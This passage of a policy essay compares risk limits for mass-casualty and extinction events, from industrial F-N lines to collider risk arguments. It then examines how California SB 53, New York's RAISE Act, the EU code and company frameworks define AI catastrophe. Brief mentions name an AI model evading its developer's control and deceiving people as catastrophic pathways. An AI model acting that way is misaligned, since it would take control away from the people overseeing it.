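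A second difficulty is that engineers cannot model much larger accidents well. They have data on how often valves and tanks fail and how gas spreads over a few kilometres. A disaster that killed millions would also involve failing hospitals, food supplies and governments, for which there is little comparable data. Bedford (2013), cited by Rheinberger and Treich, thinks it is a mistake to use past frequencies as the probabilities of rare events, especially climate catastrophes. He proposes a harm function with an additional parameter to reflect uncertainty about the probabilities, rather than leaving such events out.

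The frequencies of such accidents are also impossible to check. But a risk can be real without being detectable. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) gives an example. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that gives 0.5% of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets. Doctors would notice the five cases. Another 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. That also causes five extra cases, but nobody could detect them, because about 100 people in the group would have had lung cancer anyway, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by nine or ten.

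Finally, a limit on each site may be the wrong way to control the risk of a national disaster. A local authority can weigh a chlorine store against the jobs it provides, but it does not represent everyone a much larger accident would kill. The US Army Corps of Engineers already replaces its line with a separate review for dams that could kill more than 1,000 people. This reason does involve values, because it concerns who may accept a danger on whose behalf. CEDD (2025), Hong Kong's civil engineering department, similarly writes of landslides that setting risk criteria is "by no means a scientific matter alone". But a national or international body would still need a limit, because it would have to decide how often such a disaster may happen.

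None of these reasons implies that deaths beyond the first thousand matter less. A regulator who wants to disregard very large accidents on principle needs a different argument, for example that sufficiently small probabilities should be treated as zero.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) examines rules that treat an outcome differently once its probability falls below a threshold. American regulators use many such rules. Engineers design levees for the "100-year flood" and buildings for roughly the 475-year earthquake, and ignore anything larger. Several agencies do not regulate lifetime cancer risks below about 1 in a million. The probability floors in societal risk assessments are rules of the same kind.

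Adler finds no good basis for such thresholds in the main moral theories, so long as the person deciding has unlimited time and mental capacity. Suppose the aim is to maximise expected welfare. The value of a policy is then

P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂,

where P is the probability of some outcome, W₁ is the expected welfare if it happens and W₂ is the expected welfare if it does not. As P falls, W₁ counts for less, but it never suddenly stops counting. A rule that sets P to zero will sometimes pick a worse policy.

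Theories based on rights do not support a threshold either. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, exposes another person to a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb explodes, the thrill-seeker has wronged the victim, however small the risk was. But a ban on all risk would also forbid driving to work, which puts pedestrians at a small risk. Adler proposes weighing the benefits, which would permit the driving but not the use of the bomb.

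Officials have limited time, and Adler accepts that saving effort could justify some thresholds. But nobody knows which ones, because finding out whether a shortcut saves more than it loses would require the full calculation it was meant to avoid. Ignored outcomes can also add up. If a site has 1,000 possible accidents, each with a frequency of 1 in 200 million a year, a threshold of 1 in 100 million a year excludes them all, although one of them should happen about every 200,000 years.

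Adler also distinguishes a lack of capacity from a lack of information. People calculate expected welfare because they do not know what will happen, so being unable to check a probability is not a reason to treat it as zero.

A frequency floor, below which accidents are left out, can work well for ordinary accidents but badly for the largest ones. With a floor at 1 in 100 million a year, leaving out an accident that kills 1,000 people omits at most 0.00001 expected deaths a year, while leaving out one that kills all 8.3 billion people alive omits up to 83. If a floor is meant to save effort on risks that hardly matter, it should depend on the death toll as well as the frequency.

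### What a longer line would permit

The British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. If the line continued to 8.3 billion deaths, the world's population, it would allow an accident that kills everyone once in 830 billion years. A site whose curve followed the whole line would then have 0.23 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.075 if the line ended at 1,000. Raising the end point 8.3 million times only triples the total because each tenfold extension adds 0.023 expected deaths a year.

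Extending the line makes the limit more lenient if the old end point banned larger accidents, and stricter if it left them without a limit. The British line sets no limit past its end point, so in theory it allows a site to have an accident that kills everyone on Earth once in 100,000 years, which is 83,000 expected deaths a year. Extending the line would cut the expected deaths to 0.23 a year. No chemical site could cause such an accident, so the gap has done no harm in practice.

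With α = 2 and the same C, the total rises only from 0.01644 to 0.01645 expected deaths a year. The allowed frequency of extinction falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻²² a year, or once in 7 billion trillion years.

The harm exponent γ makes a much larger difference. The table shows the yearly harm from a site whose curve follows the line along its whole length, with a single-death accident counting as one unit of harm.

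| Slope of the line (α) | Harm exponent (γ) | Yearly harm if the line ends at 1,000 | Yearly harm if it ends at 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 166 million |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01644 | 0.01645 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

If α = 1 and γ = 2, about 95% of the 166 million units come from accidents that kill more than a tenth of humanity. A regulator who believed that harm rises with the square of the death toll could not safely extend a line with a slope of 1, but extending one with a slope of 2 would be manageable.

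### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A steep line limits the harm from a permitted site, but it does not help a government choose between dangers. If γ = 2, killing all 8.3 billion people is as bad as about 7 × 10¹⁹ separate deaths. A 10⁻¹⁸ chance of extinction, which is the chance of guessing an 18-digit number on the first try, would then be as bad as 69 separate deaths. A government using this exponent should let 60 people die in separate accidents if that were the only way to remove that chance.

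Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if, for any harm that is certain to happen, the rule ranks a tiny chance of some vast enough harm as worse. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger tries to get a victim's money by making an absurd threat or promise. If the victim doubts it, the stranger raises the stakes, and a victim who multiplies probability by value may hand over the money. One response is to ignore probabilities below a threshold, but Adler's objections apply to it. Another is to limit how large the harm can be.

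If every death counts equally, extinction has the weight of one death multiplied by the size of the population. It then outweighs one certain death only if its probability is above 1 in 8.3 billion. That threshold is still very small, but it is about 8 billion times larger than the threshold with γ = 2.

The economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" describes a related problem in the economics of climate change. It concerns "fat-tailed" risks, for which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. If the probability falls more slowly than the harm grows, the expected harm is infinite, and no amount of spending on prevention would be too much. Rheinberger and Treich report that Weitzman therefore argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess such risks.

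The result depends on how harm is counted as a loss approaches everything a society has. With the harm function that economists often assume for wealth, losing 99% counts as 100 times the amount lost, losing 99.9% counts as 1,000 times, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Much of the debate about the theorem has concerned this type of function, and in 2013 Millner proposed an alternative that reduces the contribution of catastrophes. If the worst loss has a finite value, the calculation gives an answer again, but the answer can depend heavily on how bad someone judges the end of humanity to be.

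In 2004, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he set the value per life high to reflect the horror of extinction. They put the US Environmental Protection Agency's value at roughly $8 million, so Posner's is 3.5 times as high. Raising the number of deaths to an exponent of about 1.05 would have the same effect for 12 billion deaths, whereas an exponent of 2 would multiply the value of each life by 12 billion. Others think even Posner's figure is far too low.

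### Kent's limits for a particle collider

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) worked out what an acceptable risk of destroying the Earth might be. His example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. To avoid relying on theory alone, they also looked for evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature and should have produced strangelets too if the collider could.

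Two groups used this evidence to set upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars and calculated a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon and calculated bounds from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. In the first version of their paper, they described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after criticism from Kent.

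Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then 6 billion. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. The true risk could be zero, but Kent argues that if a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would accept a risk that large. He thinks the collider would clearly never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and concludes that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone should also be unacceptable. The leader of a similar safety panel at CERN called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population.

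The argument holds only if γ is at least 1, meaning that 6 billion deaths together are at least as bad as 6 billion separate ones. Kent treats this as a standard principle of risk analysis. With Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84, the same bound would be equivalent to only about three separate deaths, but that exponent comes from road accidents and hardly applies to the destruction of the Earth.

To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British rules for burying solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent read this as a limit on events that kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is 1.2 billion times worse if every death counts equally, so the limit should be 1.2 billion times lower:

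10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This limit line has α = 1, meaning that Kent adds nothing for aversion to large death tolls. Scaling with the square of the toll would have given a limit of about 7 × 10⁻²⁵. His limit is still about 2,000 times stricter than the extended British line, because its anchor constant C is 0.000005 instead of 0.01.

The starting point of Kent's scaling is open to question. The board's figures limit the risk to the most exposed people, and limits on individual risk do not normally become stricter when more people share the danger. Kent's scaling therefore adds a societal risk limit that the board's rule, as he describes it, did not contain. In addition, the board's upper limit for the whole facility was 1 in 100,000, and using that figure would make the result ten times more lenient.

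Kent then included future generations. He supposed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, with lifespans of 100 years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is about 10 million times the present population, so Kent lowered the limit by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. He left out any settlement of other planets, which would make the number larger. Discounting future lives would make the number much smaller. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all future lives together would count for only about as much as the people alive now, and the limit would be about half of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. But Kent sees no good reason to value a stranger in the future less than a stranger today.

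Even so, squaring today's death toll gives extinction roughly 700 times as much weight as Kent's count of future lives does.

### Objections to such strict limits

Critics told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of research. He replies that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already includes them, because those deaths would be unacceptable despite everything the collider might discover. He concedes that a full cost-benefit analysis could justify a less strict limit than 10⁻¹⁵, since a physics experiment might have a greater chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives. But such an analysis would show that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible, as physicists had told the public.

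Another objection is that the limits are utopian and would stop much of human activity. Kent doubts this. He thinks further theoretical work and a series of small, careful experiments could have considerably reduced the bounds on the collider's risk. If a consistent policy proved impossible, he would reconsider it. Some people also say that a species, like a person, may reasonably accept small risks for a richer life. Kent finds this arguable, but he thinks policy should focus on saving lives because more people share that value than any alternative.

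Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below 10⁻⁹ a year. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might cause human extinction, which puts the natural risk at roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that the existence of one risk does not justify imposing another. A company that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many die naturally. With a world population of 6 billion, the asteroid test would allow up to six expected deaths a year from a single experiment.

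It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. Hansson observes that, for outsiders, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a risk. If a safety argument has a 1 in a million chance of containing a serious mistake, it cannot by itself establish a risk a billion times smaller. Kent recognises that the bounds for the collider depend on assumptions, and that nobody had measured how much confidence to place in them. An assessor would therefore have no reliable estimate to compare with Kent's limits, and in practice the limits would require physicists to explain why a catastrophe is impossible.

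That may still be better than relying on intuition. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

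### Tonn's limit for extinction

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) proposed limits based on duties to people not yet born. Its three criteria, fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options, each gave an acceptable extinction risk of 10⁻²⁰ or less. Deaths among people now alive could hardly justify such a low limit, since a 10⁻²⁰ chance of killing all 8.3 billion of them is less than a billionth of one expected death.

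The table compares the proposals, using Kent's population of 6 billion. The last column shows how far Dar and colleagues' bound for the collider, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, exceeds each limit, with Tonn's figure taken as yearly.

| Limit on the risk of killing everyone | Yearly probability | The collider's bound is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 2 times |
| British line, extended | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1,200 times |
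| Kent, people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times |
| Tonn | 10⁻²⁰ | 200 billion times |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times |
| Old Dutch line, extended | 2.8 × 10⁻²³ | 72 trillion times |

The risk from asteroids alone exceeds Tonn's limit by a factor of about 100 billion, so the limit cannot be a cap on the total risk humanity faces. It could apply to each new activity, or be a reason to keep reducing the total. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) examines what society should do when an estimated risk exceeds the acceptable threshold.

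### Parfit and the last one per cent

Kent asks whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. The philosopher Derek Parfit had posed the same question by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. According to *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent everything that might have followed.

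No plausible harm exponent γ gives Parfit's answer, that the last 1% of deaths would add more harm than the first 99%. If the harm of killing everyone is 1, the harm of killing 99% is 0.99^γ, which is 0.99 for γ = 1 and 0.98 for γ = 2. Parfit's answer requires 0.99^γ to be below ½, so γ would have to be about 69 or higher. With γ = 69, an accident that killed two people would be about 600 billion billion times as bad as one that killed one person.

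Someone who agrees with Parfit therefore needs a harm function with a jump. Every death could count equally, with a separate loss added at the point where humanity cannot recover. That loss must be equivalent to at least 8.1 billion deaths for the difference between killing 99% and 100% of people to be greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Kent's count of future lives would make it equivalent to about 10¹⁷ deaths.

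The jump could come below 100%. According to the 2025 paper *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause extinction by killing virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and leaving any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Nobody knows how few survivors would be too few, so a limit with a jump would have to allow for that uncertainty.

### What people think of extinction

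Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of Parfit's question, changing 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows how many chose the last two.

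| What participants considered | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually recover and have an almost perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Most people considered extinction uniquely bad only when the researchers told them to expect a wonderful future. Among Oxford students, the share who held this view rose from 37% on the basic question to 77% when they were told to expect such a future. Among people recruited for their commitment to reducing extinction risks, 86% already agreed with Parfit on the basic question that extinction is uniquely bad.

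Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. In support of this, a one-paragraph reminder roughly doubled the share who gave Parfit's answer in both countries. But the sterility question suggests that neglect is only part of the explanation. In that version no one dies, though humanity still goes extinct if everyone becomes sterile. More than half of the participants in each country still did not give Parfit's answer, and some of them may place little value on whether humanity continues.

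The change from 99% to 80% also makes the answers harder to interpret. At 80%, the second difference is greater whenever γ is above about 3.1. A participant could therefore give Parfit's answer because of a strong aversion to large death tolls, without thinking about future generations.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in three American and Chinese samples thought it would be bad if humanity went extinct within about a century. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. This suggests that many people care about the long term when someone lists it as a consideration.

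Yet they gave it far less weight than Kent and Tonn do. Asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%. People can want to reduce a danger without putting it above healthcare and poverty, so these figures are not the risks they would accept. The figures do show how little people adjust for scale. In one experiment, some participants first answered the same question about a danger to a city of a million people. Someone who counts deaths equally should set a threshold about 8,000 times lower for all of humanity than for the city. Since the city threshold cannot exceed 100%, the threshold for humanity should be at most about 1 in 8,000. The median answer for humanity was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who had not considered the city.

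A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not lower people's thresholds either. As with smaller accidents, a regulator cannot find the right exponent by asking the public.

### If future people have no separate value

Kent's limit of 10⁻²² depends on the view that preventing a future life is a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that view. They think that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, that a person who never exists has missed nothing, and that couples who decide against having children do not wrong the children they might have had. Kent admits that it is hard to say who is harmed when future generations are lost. He accepts that his argument will not persuade anyone who thinks extinction is hardly worse than a disaster that spares a few people.

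He finds some support in the radiation board's guidelines, which require that people living at any time in the future be protected at least as well as people alive now. But the guidelines concern people who will exist and might be poisoned by buried waste, and a duty not to harm them does not imply a duty to make sure that they are born.

One objection to this view is that, if everyone became painlessly sterile, it would count the grief and loneliness of the last generation but not the end of humanity. Those who hold it can reply that the last generation would lose a great deal, including the point of much of its work. They can also object to a limit based on the opposite view. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of extinction, raises the problem of researchers building their own assumptions into analyses that affect people with other values. Kent himself thinks that policy should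 follow the majority's view, though nobody had established what that was when he wrote.

Giving future people no separate value does not justify stopping the line at 1,000 deaths, because extinction would still kill 8.3 billion people. The extended British line would allow that once in 830 billion years. Adding Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would change the limit only for disasters from which humanity could not recover. Their permitted frequency would drop to about 10⁻¹⁹ a year, some 12 million times lower than the line allows for 8.3 billion deaths.

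## How AI laws and company frameworks define mass-casualty harm

Lawmakers and companies have begun to write rules for AI systems that might cause disasters, but none of those rules sets a limit that gets stricter as the number of deaths rises. California and New York define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, which puts one that kills 51 people in the same class as one that kills 5 billion. The European Union's code of practice doesn't specify a number of deaths. None of the three sets a limit on how often a disaster may happen, and the companies that build the systems decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

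### More than 50 people

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

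- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

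Early versions of both laws set a higher casualty threshold. The original New York State Senate bill set it at 100 or more people, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100. The property threshold stayed at $1 billion, so halving the casualty threshold to 50 raised the damage treated as equivalent to one victim from about $10 million to $20 million. Neither final law explains the choice of 50.

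HSE's 2001 criterion for British industrial sites uses nearly the same death toll, but also sets a frequency of once in 5,000 years. The American laws use only the word "material", without specifying how probable a material risk is or whether a less probable risk can be material if more people would die. When American courts decide whether a possible event is material to investors, they weigh its probability against its size. SB 53 does not require courts to apply the same test, but if one did, a risk of 5,000 deaths could be material at a hundredth of the probability needed for 50 deaths, which would give the definition a slope of −1.

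### What the threshold leaves out

The definition determines what the laws require developers to write about. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. The developer sets its own thresholds, which may be "multiple-tiered". It could therefore create a separate tier for disasters that kill millions, but the laws do not require one.

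Both legislatures also say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the closest either law comes to a slope, but it states an intent without giving a formula. New York's fines do not rise with the death toll either. The law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and imposes them for failures such as misleading statements, missing reports and breaches of the company's own framework.

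Suppose a developer can release a model in one of two ways. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 60 people, and the second has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of one that kills 6 billion. The second halves the probability of a catastrophe as the laws define it, but raises expected deaths from 0.06 a year to 3 million. A report that gave only the probability of a "catastrophic" incident would not show this increase.

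The threshold also leaves out smaller accidents, however many occur. If a model contributed to 1,000 incidents that killed 40 people each, none would count as a catastrophe, but a single incident that killed 60 would. As a harm function, the threshold is zero up to 50 deaths, jumps at 51 and then stays flat. It gives large accidents extra weight at the jump, but additional deaths above it add nothing.

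The duty to report incidents starts at a much lower level of harm. In both California and New York, a developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

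### The EU code's matrix without numbers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not specify a death toll for any of them.

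Unlike the American laws, the code requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk. Companies can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or as ranges of percentages and euros of damage. A company that used numbers and marked which combinations it would accept would have something like the French table for industrial sites, from which the Danish EPA worked out slopes. But the code does not specify which combinations are acceptable. If a company's top severity category is just "high", a disaster with 1,000 deaths and one with a billion may both fall into that category.

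To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies define tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, for instance because tests may not reveal all of the model's capabilities. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must set it in advance, so they cannot relax it when a release is due.

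The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The ten-day deadline does not change with the number of deaths, although the report on a more severe incident should be more detailed.

### Company frameworks

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Those frameworks contained no probability limits for legislators to copy into law.

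The death tolls that companies have named are much higher than 50. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as an example of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The companies' definitions therefore start at about the highest death toll that the British and Hong Kong limits for industrial sites cover.

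| Rule or policy | Harm that counts | Limit on its probability | Higher class for larger tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | None; same wording | None |
| EU code of practice | No death toll | None; companies make estimates and set their own tiers | None required |
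| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |

Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version set out capability levels and the safeguards needed at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a chapter on "risk reports", provides for external review of them, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. The policy still has capability thresholds, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified the one for AI research and development, which concerns AI doubling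 the rate of progress.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference and compares AI with older industries. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

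The risk a model adds can change even when its capabilities do not. Suppose 20 groups a year would use an AI model to attempt an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Each group's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 without the model and 3 in 100,000 with it. The model therefore adds 20 × 2/100,000, or 1 in 2,500, to the yearly risk. If the company's customer checks keep out 19 of the 20 groups, the added risk falls to 1 in 50,000. A test of the model's capabilities would give the same result in both cases.

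Koessler and colleagues also distinguish compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the two American laws. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but is a very rough guide to danger, so they would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable probability for each kind of harm, then map how a model could lead to that harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. The company would base day-to-day decisions mostly on the capability threshold, because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than estimates of how many people it might kill.

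This would make the reasons for a threshold visible. Without a common measure of risk, a company might unknowingly be much stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder to accept whatever risk a model poses once it is ready to sell.

A risk threshold can set different limits for large accidents of different sizes. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of probability and severity, often shown on an F-N graph. An AI risk threshold could take the same form, but whoever sets it would have to choose the slope of the limit line.

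### Why the frameworks avoid probabilities

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from and that researchers poorly understand how AI models work and why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society.

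A second problem is that a company required to keep its estimated risk below a limit has a reason to estimate low. One remedy is to divide the estimate among assessors who don't see the overall result. For a biological attack, each assessor could judge how much a model helps with one of five stages, from the first idea to the release. This makes it harder to aim for a particular answer, but errors can multiply. If all five assessors are too low by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be too low by a factor of 243.

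Companies can also argue that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose producers are not responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator would have to specify which harms count. They think the case for limits is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company between the developer and the user could be held responsible.

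Someone has to decide how much a life is worth and how to weigh deaths against scientific progress, and companies already do this each time they release a model. Leaving out the number makes it harder for others to see what they decided.

These objections justify caution about estimates more than they justify having no limit. The Dutch had a limit for industrial sites even though nobody could check the lowest frequencies, but their software included failure rates for tanks and pipes. No comparable record exists for loss of control over an AI model.

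Capability thresholds were still the norm in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review published that month, found that these thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is. Meta uses them to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to trigger increasingly strict safeguards. Many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires.

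### Marginal risk has no ceiling

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This is reasonable up to a point, because terrorism predates AI and withholding information that anyone can find in a library prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

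The difficulty is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with each release, small increases can add up without limit, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose no new model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the models already available. After 50 releases that each add the full amount, the chance has risen by about 1 in 200, although every model passed. If the baseline had stayed at the world before the first release, the second model would have failed.

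Competition makes it easier to overlook a model's danger when companies count only the risk it adds. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models ready for release. Each can argue that its model adds almost no risk because the other company is about to release a similar one. Both then release their models without counting the danger. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

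SB 53 closes part of this loophole. It excludes risks from information only if the public can already get that information in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The EU code is more permissive. A company does not need outside evaluators to test a new model if it is no more capable and no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Comparing the two models can show that the new one is about as safe as the old one, but not how dangerous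 either is.

### Adding up the risks

Even a company that kept each risk within a limit would also need a limit on the total. If ten dangers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues report that, in their frameworks, companies mostly judge risks one at a time, often without specifying how to combine them, so it is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

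American regulators faced a simpler version of this problem with rocket launches. They used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues explain that the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the sum of the old ones. The three risks can be added because the harm from each can be measured in the same unit. A company that wanted to add deaths from a biological attack to the effects of mass manipulation would first need a common unit.

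Some researchers are trying to supply the missing numbers. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much a model changes that chance. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Others propose requiring companies to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the probability of a model causing a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley suggest thresholds for harms that capability tests tend to miss, such as deception and discrimination.

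None of this establishes what level of risk is acceptable, and neither would copying another industry's limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The alternative is to weigh costs against benefits. Shipping regulators did this by calculating the ratio of benefit to risk in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model made it.

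Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable. Another bill in the New York State Senate would move AI in that direction by requiring state officials to adopt minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The officials would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, and whether that level should be lower for an accident that kills 5 billion people than for one that kills 51.

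## What the limits would require of AI if extended

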